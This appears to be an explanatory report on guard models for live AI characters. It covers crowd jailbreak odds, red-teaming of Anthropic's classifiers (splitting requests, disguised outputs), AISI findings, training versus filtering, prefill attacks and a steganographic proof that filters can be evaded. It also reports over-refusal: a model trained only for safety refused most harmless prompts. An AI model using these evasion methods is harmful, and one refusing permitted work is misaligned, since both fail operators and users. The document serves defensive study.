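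An operator can avoid some of this tradeoff by checking flagged utterances again, as FreoStream does. The filter with 90% recall raises only about 65 flags in ten hours, or one every nine minutes, so a much slower and more expensive guard could review each one. If the second guard dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correct flags, the show would have six false alarms instead of 60 and still catch 5.1 harmful utterances. Of the remaining flags, 46% would be correct. A person could also review the flags if the broadcast delay was long enough. The first guard's threshold should be fairly low because the second guard checks only what the first one flags.

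Before choosing, an operator can count false alarms by running the guard on a few hours of recordings from past shows. Measuring recall is much harder. At six harmful utterances per show, finding 100 would take about 167 hours of recordings, and somebody would have to read all 100,000 utterances in them, because the guard doesn't flag the harmful ones it misses.

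## How well do guard models withstand people trying to defeat them?

Most of the error rates above come from text whose writers were not trying to beat a filter. People who are trying to beat one can look for its weak spots, change their approach after each failure and tell others what works. The best filters now withstand attacks by experts for hours or days, but mainly on a few subjects such as biological weapons. We have much less evidence on insults and hate speech, which are more common problems for a live character.

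A jailbreak is an input designed to make a system produce what its safeguards forbid, and a universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden questions in a field. Companies search for both through red-teaming, which means measuring a system's defences by inviting or paying people to attack it.

### Why a crowd is different

A single user trying to make a chatbot misbehave eventually runs out of ideas or patience. A livestream audience contains many people with different ideas, and they can all see which messages the character answers and which make it say "filtered". Anyone who succeeds gets a clip that doesn't show the thousands of failed attempts.

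Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting something offensive past the filter, and viewers make 20,000 independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 20,000 | 86% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

To keep the chance of even one failure in 20,000 attempts down to 1%, the operator would need a system that fails only about once in two million attempts.

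Real attempts are not independent, because many viewers send the same message. If the 20,000 messages included only 500 different ones, and every copy got the same result, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 5%. Repeating a message can still help, though, because it may get a different result the next time.

The chance rises further if viewers learn from earlier attempts. Suppose their success rate starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles after every 5,000 attempts because they build on whatever came closest. The average number of successes in 20,000 attempts is then 7.5, compared with 2 without learning, and the chance of at least one is over 99.9%.

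Once somebody finds a trick that works, others can repeat it until the operator fixes the problem. If 100 players a minute copy a trick that works half the time, and the fix takes 30 minutes, the AI will give another 1,500 offensive replies before the fix is in place.

How quickly a crowd can make attempts depends on the type of product. An AI livestreamer that answers one message every six seconds needs about 33 hours to answer 20,000 of them, however many people are watching. In a game where each player talks to a separate copy of the character, 20,000 players could make that many attempts in a minute or two.

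Limiting the attempts per person helps only if a few people make most of them. If 500 viewers make 40 attempts each, a limit of five per viewer cuts the total from 20,000 to 2,500 and the chance that at least one succeeds from 86% to 22%. If 20,000 viewers make one attempt each, the limit changes nothing.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to stop its Claude models from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version.

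The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what the classifiers should allow and what they should block. For example, it allows explanations of household chemicals and blocks help with buying restricted ones. The team used a language model without the usual safety training to write examples of allowed and blocked requests and replies. The team then translated and reworded these examples and added known jailbreak styles, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise harmful content in many forms.

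One classifier judged the user's prompt, and another, a streaming guard, judged the reply. After each token, the guard estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful, and the software stopped the reply if the estimate passed a threshold.

To test a prototype, the team invited 405 people, some of them experienced red-teamers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. The team estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but some people extracted some harmful information.

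The team traced one apparently successful entry to a software fault that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the reply.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so the team trained a more practical version, which increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It raised the share of attacks the system refused from 14% to over 95% on a collection written by software.

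The paper's main results therefore come from different versions of the classifiers. Human red-teamers failed to find a universal jailbreak for the strict prototype. The acceptable refusal rate comes from its replacement, which researchers tested with automated attacks. Anthropic has since reported that bug bounty participants found one universal jailbreak for the classifiers.

### The January 2026 successor

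Cunningham and colleagues began work on the next version by attacking the old design again. Two kinds of attack worked. One split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately. The other had the model disguise its reply, sometimes so thoroughly that it made sense only to someone who had also read the prompt. A classifier that read only the reply was unlikely to catch the second kind.

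These disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of very difficult science questions, the protected model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another. The team still considered the disguises a serious problem, because the loss varied so much between them that attackers could probably find some that reduce accuracy less.

The team tried three changes in turn.

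An exchange classifier is a single classifier that judges the prompt first, then checks each batch of reply tokens together with the prompt. This makes coded language easier to recognise, and would also help with remarks like Neuro-sama's about the Holocaust. However, the exchange classifier used a larger model to read replies and needed 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers.

In a **classifier cascade**, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag triggers a second check, not a refusal. It used about a third as much compute per exchange as the stronger classifier, which received about 10% of the traffic, so screening 100 exchanges took about as much compute as 43 checks by the stronger classifier. Newer models and more efficient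 software further reduced the compute needed.

In the final version, a linear probe replaces the low-compute classifier. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system then combines their scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to fool than a text-based classifier, because an attacker can influence what the model writes more easily than its internal activity.

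The team hired red-teamers to try to make each version answer eight questions about weapons. It counted a finding as high-risk if one method got answers to at least six of the eight, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. This table includes the team's rebuild of the 2025 design.

| Version | High-risk findings | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computation, compared with the rebuild |
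|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. None of them found a method that got all eight questions answered, whereas four of the 13 findings against the rebuilt design did. The single high-risk finding took 30 hours of work.

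Anthropic reports that the final version adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the original. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That overstates the new design's improvement, because the rebuilt 2025 design already refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final version refused about a third less than the rebuild, but slightly more than either of the intermediate versions.

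At a refusal rate of 0.05%, an AI livestreamer that speaks 6,000 times in a ten-hour show would be interrupted only about three times. But Anthropic's classifiers target a narrow subject that hardly ever comes up in normal conversation, so that rate would be much harder to match with a filter for insults.

### How strong is the improvement?

There were few high-risk findings. At the rebuilt design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, but would still produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together had eight findings in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rebuilt design's rate. The evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the final version is the best of the three.

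The rounds also differed in other ways. The rebuilt design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two versions protected Claude Opus 4, and the last protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two rounds, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave the testers sample questions with scoring criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid less for methods that worked on only some questions. Better information and larger prizes should have made the testers more effective, but the lower payments may have discouraged them from submitting partial successes, some of which would have counted as high-risk.

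An "attempt" here is one message. The testers sent about 114 messages per hour to the final version, and most were presumably steps in a longer search. It would therefore be a mistake to use 1 in 198,000 in the crowd formula, where it would give a 10% chance of a success in 20,000 attempts. The successful tester found a working method through 30 hours of deliberate work and could then have used it repeatedly.

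Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the month after the paper came out, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### What government testers have found

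AISI is a British government body that tests leading AI systems, often in partnership with the companies that make them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025 and covers two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

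Some systems had become much harder to defeat, though. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on questions about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the older one and more than seven hours for the newer one. AISI expects a beginner would take far longer.

The ten-minute attack on the older system used a weakness that was already public, so the tester mainly had to find it and apply it. The seven-hour attack required a new weakness. On a livestream, once one viewer's trick works, the rest of the audience can reuse it.

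The protection also varied widely between subjects. Jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025). AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. It suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to protect, because companies can block more requests without annoying customers.

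An operator can't count on a more capable model to resist attacks better. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in the models' general ability explained less than 10% of the differences in how well they resisted attacks. AISI concludes that the developer's effort matters more. An upgrade can even weaken protection if the new model handles a language that the filter doesn't. Some guard models perform very badly outside English, so the operator of a multilingual character should retest the filter after every change of model.

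Models with publicly available weights were much easier to attack, partly because anyone with a copy can switch off the filter or cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. This matters less for a live character that uses such a model, because viewers can only message the operator's copy and cannot switch off its filter.

### Fixed attacks and testers who adapt

A developer can test a filter on a fixed collection of recorded attacks, or ask people to attack it and adjust their attacks as they go. A fixed collection takes little effort to use, and the developer can run it again after every update to check that the filter hasn't become worse. But when a recorded attack fails, the test moves on to the next one, whereas a human attacker would try to work out why it failed and change it.

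Anthropic's 2025 classifiers stopped over 95% of the automated attacks, but people later found 13 high-risk weaknesses in a rebuilt version of the same design. The comparison is imperfect because the developers had changed the models and settings in between. Still, anyone who saw only the automated result would probably have expected the system to hold up better.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared their probes and classifiers on a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. Used alone, the best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. However, the red-teamers had been attacking other versions and could not adapt their attacks to the probe. The paper recommends regular human red-teaming alongside automated tests, because developers who rely on automated tests may fit the filter to a limited set of cases.

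The scoring of this collection was generous, because the team counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point in the reply. If a service releases text before checking it, the audience might already have seen most of the harmful content by then. An operator who uses such a collection should also count how many harmful words were released before each flag.

Human attackers can also be unrepresentative, and results depend on which attacks the evaluator includes. In November 2026, AISI published a case study titled *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*.

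### Anthropic's filters later in 2026

A single jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When the models returned in July, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

This test covered only one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would do against a modified or new one. Even the original technique might remain useful to an attacker who keeps trying. If it still worked 1% of the time and each try were independent, 100 tries would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

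The stricter filters also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic loosened the model's biology safeguards in August to reduce false positives, cutting the number of blocks by about 85%. The model still refused potentially dangerous work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Many of the requests blocked earlier were evidently harmless, so January's refusal rate of 0.05% is a poor guide to the filters on later models.

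Anthropic made a different choice on cyberattacks when it released Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the new model was better at hacking, so the company kept a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than those of Claude Opus 5, another current model. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, though less severe ones may exist and its testers may have missed critical ones.

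In November, Anthropic decided that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and it paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve them. The quotation is from Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which the company's chief executive argues for slowing the development of the most capable AI systems. Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also quotes it.

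A more capable model can give an attacker more dangerous help, so its filter has to be more reliable. The pause therefore does not show that the classifiers had become worse. Still, a company with about two years of work on these classifiers, paid red-teamers and access to its models' internals found them inadequate, and the maker of a talking toy probably has none of these advantages.

### Why this doesn't carry over to a live show

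Anthropic's classifiers are not trained to block racist jokes, because their constitution covers weapons. An operator could train similar classifiers on a constitution about insults and hate speech, but they would be easier to defeat for several reasons.

In Anthropic's tests, a high-risk finding required detailed answers to at least six technical questions. An attacker on a livestream needs much less, since one sentence of ten words can be enough for a damaging clip.

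Disguising the output also does less damage to an insult than to instructions for a weapon. The instructions have to be accurate, and the disguises in Anthropic's tests often spoiled the model's answers. An insult only has to be clear enough for the audience to understand. That rules out complicated codes, but regular viewers may share nicknames and running jokes that are new to the filter.

Harmful material is also harder to tell from harmless material in comedy. Few people chatting with a game character have an innocent reason to ask about making nerve gas, so a filter can be strict about the whole subject. Comedy routinely uses mockery, swearing and references to religion or sex, so a filter that was equally strict about those would ruin the show.

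Some parts of Anthropic's design should still help. An exchange classifier can recognise a reply that is offensive only in context, and a cascade can check suspicious replies more carefully without spending that extra compute on every reply. The operator could also train the classifier on examples of what the character is allowed to say. The evidence does not show how long these protections would withstand attempts by an AI livestreamer's own audience to defeat them.

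### Testing a character before launch

An operator can learn something about how well a guard model withstands attacks by inviting people to attack the character in private, but a test with no successful attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance that 3,000 independent attempts would all fail. So 3,000 failed attempts are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is much lower.

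Testers would need 30,000 clean attempts to show in the same way that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. That would take 50 hours with a livestreamer that answers every six seconds, although a text version without the voice would be much faster. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a crowd making 20,000 attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Supporting a rate of one in two million would take about six million clean attempts.

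Private testing is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving there are none. The operator could let testers see each other's results, as viewers would, and pay for each new kind of failure so that they don't all submit the same one. Cunningham and colleagues found that sample questions and scoring criteria improved the submissions they received. For a live character, the operator could similarly give testers a few examples of clips it would be embarrassed to see online.

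Testers should attack the complete product, including the voice, the delay and the software that acts on the filter's flags. In the test of Anthropic's prototype, the classifier worked, but the service still sent up to 128 extra tokens, which a character would take nearly 40 seconds to say.

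## Is it better to filter the output or to train the model?

Since determined people can get past a guard model, an operator might prefer to train the generating model to behave better. In the most direct comparison so far, training and filtering made the same small model about equally safe when it answered immediately, but training worked better when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Training also adds no delay, but a filter is easier to change and works with a rented model.

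### The same model, trained or filtered

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two experiments with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters that can answer directly or reason in writing first. In one, the Qwen team trained the model using a guard model's judgements of its replies. In the other, the team left the model unchanged and ran a streaming guard beside it, with software that deleted and rewrote flagged text.

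The team tested both approaches on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Two other models, a much larger Qwen model and WildGuard, judged whether the replies were safe. The team did not use Qwen3Guard as a judge because a model trained to pass a guard's checks may score well with that guard without being much safer.

| Replies judged safe | Original model | After training | With filter and rewriting |
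|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, large Qwen judge | 47.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Direct answers, WildGuard | 64.7% | 98.1% | 95.7% |
| With reasoning, large Qwen judge | 43.8% | 83.4% | 72.0% |
| With reasoning, WildGuard | 59.0% | 97.4% | 88.9% |

For direct answers, the scores for filtering and training differ by only 0.8 points with the Qwen judge, which could easily be chance. With WildGuard as the judge, training leads by 2.4 points. With reasoning, training leads by 11.4 points with one judge and 8.5 with the other.

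The test favoured training in one way, because the model had been trained on prompts from the same collection. It also used fixed prompts, so it can't show which method would work longer against people who change their approach after each failure. Qwen3-4B was unusually easy to provoke, and a model that already refused most of these prompts would have improved less with either method.

### Training on a guard's judgements

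The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To choose prompts, the team had the model answer each one eight times and dropped those where the replies were all safe or all unsafe, since these offered nothing to compare. That left about 13,700 prompts for training with reasoning and 6,700 for training without it.

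The first scoring rule gave a reply 1 point if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reply and any reasoning "safe", and 0 otherwise. The trained model was 99.7% safe according to the Qwen judge, but when answering directly it refused 96.6% of requests, up from 12.9%.

Under this rule, a polite refusal earns the full point on any prompt, while a helpful answer can earn no more and might earn nothing. Many of these refusals were correct, since most of the prompts were harmful. But a model that refused every harmful prompt and no harmless ones would have a refusal rate of 90.5%. If the 96.6% covers the whole test set, the model must have refused at least 134 of the 210 harmless prompts, or about 64%.

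Scores on exam-style tests barely changed, so an operator who checked only those would have missed the damage done by the training. The model went from 19.1 to 19.5 on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 41.7 to 42.0 on difficult science questions.

For the second attempt, the team added a model that scores how helpful a reply is, and combined the two judgements as follows.

| Reply | Score |
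|---|---|
| Unsafe reply or unsafe reasoning | Helpfulness score or −10, whichever is lower |
| Refusal | Helpfulness score or −5, whichever is lower |
| Anything else | Helpfulness score |

A reply with a helpfulness score of 3 would keep that score if it was a safe answer, but get −5 if it was a refusal and −10 if it was unsafe. This ranks refusals above unsafe replies but below safe, useful answers. The version in the comparison above used this scoring, and it refused only 5.3% of requests when answering directly, fewer than the original model.

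It managed this partly by finding harmless ways to answer. One test prompt was a question, supposedly for a thriller, about how someone could make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look accidental. The original model described a rigged staircase and a cover-up. The trained model left out the method and suggested working on the character's motives, planting false clues and showing the consequences.

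### Taking back the last thirty words

The filtering experiment used a method that Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *CARE*. In Qwen's version, it works like this:

1. The software hides the newest 40 tokens, about 30 words, and releases older ones to the user.
2. The streaming guard checks the reply as the model writes it.
3. If the guard flags something, the software deletes the hidden tokens and returns the generating model to its state before it wrote them.
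4. The model writes a short criticism of its own answer, which begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and continues from there.
5. The guard checks the new text. The software can repeat the process up to five times.

Much of the reduction in harmful replies comes from the self-criticism. In Hu and colleagues' tests on a different Qwen model, 12.3% of replies were harmful without any intervention. Deleting the hidden text and letting the model try again reduced this to 10.1%. With the self-criticism, it fell to 4.5%. A model that has just written something harmful will often write something similar on its next try, so a service that retries should also change the instructions.

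CARE also leaves harmless replies mostly alone. Hu and colleagues showed the value of this by testing contrastive decoding, which steers a model away from words that a deliberately unsafe model would pick. Applying it at full strength to every reply reduced harmful replies to 6.6%, but the writing became so bad that a judge almost never preferred it to GPT-4o's. Applying it only after a flag reduced harmful replies to 4.6%, and the judge preferred about half of the replies to GPT-4o's.

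Filtering the output makes the user wait. Hu and colleagues measure this delay in tokens, counting 40 at the start and another 40 for each rewrite. In the Qwen test, the average delay was 70.1 tokens for direct answers and 101.0 with reasoning. At 50 tokens a second, that is 1.4 and 2.0 seconds.

Most of those prompts were harmful, so the software rewrote text far more often than it would in ordinary conversation. With few rewrites, the wait would be close to the initial 0.8 seconds, which would just fit into the 0.9 to 1.6 seconds that the freight-negotiating voice agents had to spare. Later rewrites would seldom cause a silence in a text-first voice system, because the model writes much faster than the voice speaks.

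The software can't take back anything it has already released. If the guard detects harm only after 60 tokens, the user has already received the first 20. This may be why CARE did worse with reasoning, since Qwen's streaming guard is slower to detect harm in reasoning text.

When Hu and colleagues used a larger buffer, harmful replies fell to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens, or 2.4 seconds at the same speed. With a small buffer, allowing more retries stopped reducing harmful replies at about 4.5%. The longer wait would fit easily within an AI livestreamer's broadcast delay, but it would probably be too long for a telephone agent.

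### Computation and side effects

The operator pays for training once, before launch, and the trained model needs no more computation per reply than the original. In Qwen's comparison, the streaming guard had as many parameters as the model it guarded, so it roughly doubled the computation. The same guard would add only about 6% to the computation of a model with 70 billion parameters.

Operators who control their generating model have options that need less computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) compares several ways to detect prompts about biological weapons. One is to retrain a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier. The copy reuses the calculations from the model's earlier layers but doesn't change what the model writes.

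| Safeguard | Extra computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | About 0.1% | Between those of separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Retrained copy of the final layer | About 4% | Similar to that of a separate classifier that costs 25% |

The cost figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because the researchers work at Anthropic and could not reveal the details of its models. They also didn't let anyone attack these classifiers directly.

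Training can affect abilities that have nothing to do with safety. After the second kind of training, Qwen3-4B's score on the science questions fell from 55.9 to 51.2 when it reasoned first. A filter leaves the model's abilities intact but can keep users from benefiting from them. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable with strong filters and Claude Mythos with fewer. The two scored 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points to a footnote in which Anthropic attributes this gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

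### Which one wrongly refuses more?

Qwen's comparison can't settle this, because the team published no refusal rate for CARE. Quality scores for the replies rose with CARE, from 50.0 to 66.4 for direct answers, but the same large Qwen model judged both quality and safety, so it may have given replies higher quality scores just for being safe.

Another experiment suggests that trained models and filters overreact to different things. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested Google's Gemma 2, which has had ordinary safety training, and the guard model Llama Guard 4 on harmless questions. Gemma refused 14.0% of the questions in XSTest, which sound dangerous, while Llama Guard flagged 1.3%. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Gemma refused 0.2% and Llama Guard flagged 13.2%.

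A service that filtered the output and also trained the model would make the mistakes of each method. Its operator should therefore count wrongful refusals across the whole system, testing it with typical examples of what its own audience says.

### Repairing the system after an incident

Filters are much quicker to repair than models. Epic fixed Darth Vader's swearing within half an hour, presumably by changing a rule or an instruction. A new classifier takes longer. In June, after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a classifier to block that technique, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

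The company also put a lot of staff time into the original filters. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards.

Changing the main model is riskier than filtering its output. In their study of costs, Cunningham and colleagues warned that building the safeguard into the model itself could have side effects, make problems harder to fix later and complicate training. The developer would also have to check that the retrained model could still do everything else.

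A filter is just as easy to relax. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the August change, which the company made by updating the safeguards of a model already on sale.

### Characters that are meant to be rude

A sarcastic game character needs to insult people without being hateful. Qwen3Guard's policy puts insults and offensive language in the same category as threats and discrimination, so a model trained on its judgements would probably become more polite than the writers intended. An operator with its own model could instead train it on a policy written for the character. The operator would need a guard that could apply that policy, as well as many examples of acceptable and unacceptable jokes.

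If such training worked, it would suit comedy better than a filter, because a well-trained character would find a different joke and finish it instead of being interrupted in the middle of one. CARE's rewriting falls somewhere between the two. Its standard apology would sound absurd coming from a villain, but the exact words don't seem to matter much. When Hu and colleagues replaced the apology with "...wait...", 4.4% of replies were harmful, compared with 4.5% before. An operator could probably write a version that sounded like the character, though nobody seems to have tested this.

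Filters let the operator set different limits for different audiences. The same character could swear on a late-night stream and have a stricter filter in the afternoon. But a wide safety margin like the one Anthropic gives its classifiers would work badly for comedy, because much of the best material is close to the limit.

### What an operator can change when renting

A company that rents its generating model can still add a guard, hold back text and ask for a new version when the guard flags it. To reproduce CARE exactly, the company would have to return the model to an earlier internal state, which rented services don't generally allow. It could instead send the approved part of the reply back with a new instruction, but this would be slower.

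Retraining is harder. Some providers let customers adjust a model with their own examples, but the Qwen team's method needs control of the whole training process. Customers can still write instructions for the model or switch to one that behaves better. When a toy maker or a small game studio uses a model, whoever makes that model usually decides how to train it, and the filter is one of the few things the company using it can control directly.

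### Does the trained model share the guard's blind spots?

Training rewards any reply that the guard passes. If the guard misses a kind of harm, training won't discourage it, and may encourage it if those replies score well for helpfulness. Karne found in tests that Qwen3Guard was much worse at recognising indirectly worded requests than blunt ones. A model trained on its judgements could therefore learn to express harmful things politely. Nobody has shown that this happened to Qwen3-4B, and both independent judges rated its replies far safer after training.

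The overlap becomes more of a problem when an operator trains a model with a guard and then uses the same guard as its filter. CARE reduced the unsafe share of direct answers from 52.5% to 14.3%, a 73% reduction. The trained model's unsafe share was 13.5%, and the same reduction would bring it down to 3.7%. The real figure would probably be higher, because training has already removed many of the replies that the guard detects, and those left are more likely to be ones it misses. The Qwen team didn't test the combination.

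Safeguards that work differently should overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different classifiers gave the same attacks, and found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier matched less closely than those of two separate classifiers. The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the others, so the difference probably came from its reading the model's activations instead of its words.

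This finding covers two kinds of filter, and it doesn't show how well a probe would catch the remaining mistakes of a model trained on a guard's judgements. A probe also depends on the model under attack, so an attack that changes the model's activations might defeat both the model and the probe. Still, an operator who trains a model with one company's guard would do well to filter with a probe or with another developer's guard. The operator should check how that other guard was trained, since several newer ones were trained using Qwen's.

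### How far into a reply does training reach?

Safety training used to affect mainly the start of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) drew attention to this weakness. A model that had learned to open with "I can't help with that" was safe when it did, but if its first few words were compliant, it tended to keep complying.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with harmful replies from a GPT model that they had trained to misbehave. They used the opening of each reply as the start of another model's answer and let that model continue. After 25 harmful tokens, several models' refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, whose training went deeper, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

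Developers can train a model to stop partway through a reply, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. This table gives the range of results on four sets of harmful requests, after 500 harmful tokens.

| System | Stopped the reply |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 with ordinary safety training | 0% to 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 trained to refuse mid-reply | 47% to 61% |
| Llama Guard 4, checking the same text | 91% to 95% |

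More recent training has an effect further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that trains the model in stages, and measured how strongly the trained model suppressed each token of 200 harmful replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method. The measurements stopped at token 128, less than 40 seconds into a spoken reply.

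Viewers can't normally write the opening of a character's reply, but a clever prompt or an unlucky choice of words can still lead the model to produce a first harmful phrase, and it may then continue. A streaming guard is most useful at that point, because it can check later words as easily as the first.

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to make better use of a model's existing training. Chat software puts a marker before each of the model's turns, and a safety-trained model has learned to refuse harmful requests right after that marker. Every 100 tokens, the software copies the unfinished reply, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the reply continue. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to more than 95%, even after 500 harmful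 tokens.

A linear probe that read the activations at the inserted marker did better still, stopping close to 100% of harmful replies at depths of up to 2,500 tokens in every model the team could examine internally. It even worked on a DeepSeek model that seldom refused anything at that point. The activations evidently carried a clear sign of harm even while the model kept writing. This kind of filtering is closely connected to training, because the probe relies on a signal that safety training appears to strengthen.

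### Can a small filter ever catch everything?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that under certain conditions it can't. Their main theorem is about filters that check prompts, and it makes four assumptions:

- The filter can't inspect the model's internals.
- The filter does much less computation than the model.
- Harmless prompts vary enough for someone to hide a message in their wording.
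- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a long series of steps.

A standard time-lock puzzle starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. The result is:

r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret primes. In a tiny example, the primes are 7 and 11, so n = 77. Starting from 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16.

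Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut by multiplying 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, finding that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculating 2⁴ = 16. With enormous primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut is still quick, but anyone without the primes has to do every squaring. Using more computers doesn't help, because each step needs the result of the one before.

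In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key. The result is a string of digits that look random. The attacker also has a program that writes harmless prompts, choosing at random wherever several words would fit. The attacker uses the digits to make these choices instead, so a 0 might produce "cat" and a 1 "dog". The finished prompt looks exactly like a harmless one. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter would have to solve the puzzle too, and it doesn't have time.

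So no amount of training data can guarantee that a fast, external prompt filter will catch every harmful prompt to every possible model. We can conclude much less about the filters that companies use, because Ball and colleagues built the model in their proof specially to decode hidden messages, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem doesn't show how often a filter fails with an ordinary chatbot, or that training would succeed where a filter fails. It also doesn't apply to probes, which read the model's internals.

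A milder version of the problem occurs in practice. The red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's older classifiers had the model use disguises that the filter couldn't follow. A more capable model can understand more of these disguises, so upgrading the model while keeping the same small guard may weaken protection.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters that holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. The proof assumes a kind of harm that the filter has no practical way to recognise from the text. Their example is a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. They accept that output filtering is easy if the harm is easy to recognise.

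Most of the harm a live character can do is much closer to the easy case for filtering. No audience will solve a time-lock puzzle while listening, and a filter with more context could learn the running jokes that regular viewers share.

The paper concludes that developers can't separate a system's intelligence from its judgement, so safety has to come partly from inside the model. This is reasonable advice, but it goes further than the theorems prove. The paper argues in part that a filter as capable as the model would make the model unnecessary, but a filter has a much narrower job. For example, a filter for a comedy stream has to recognise a hateful joke, which is easier than writing a good one.

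### Using both

Anthropic, for example, trains its current models to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers during conversations and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. The training applies wherever the model is used, while the classifiers can differ between products.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the latest version of a model that the company sells under both names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Without safeguards separate from the model, the company would have had to train two models or give every customer the same limits.

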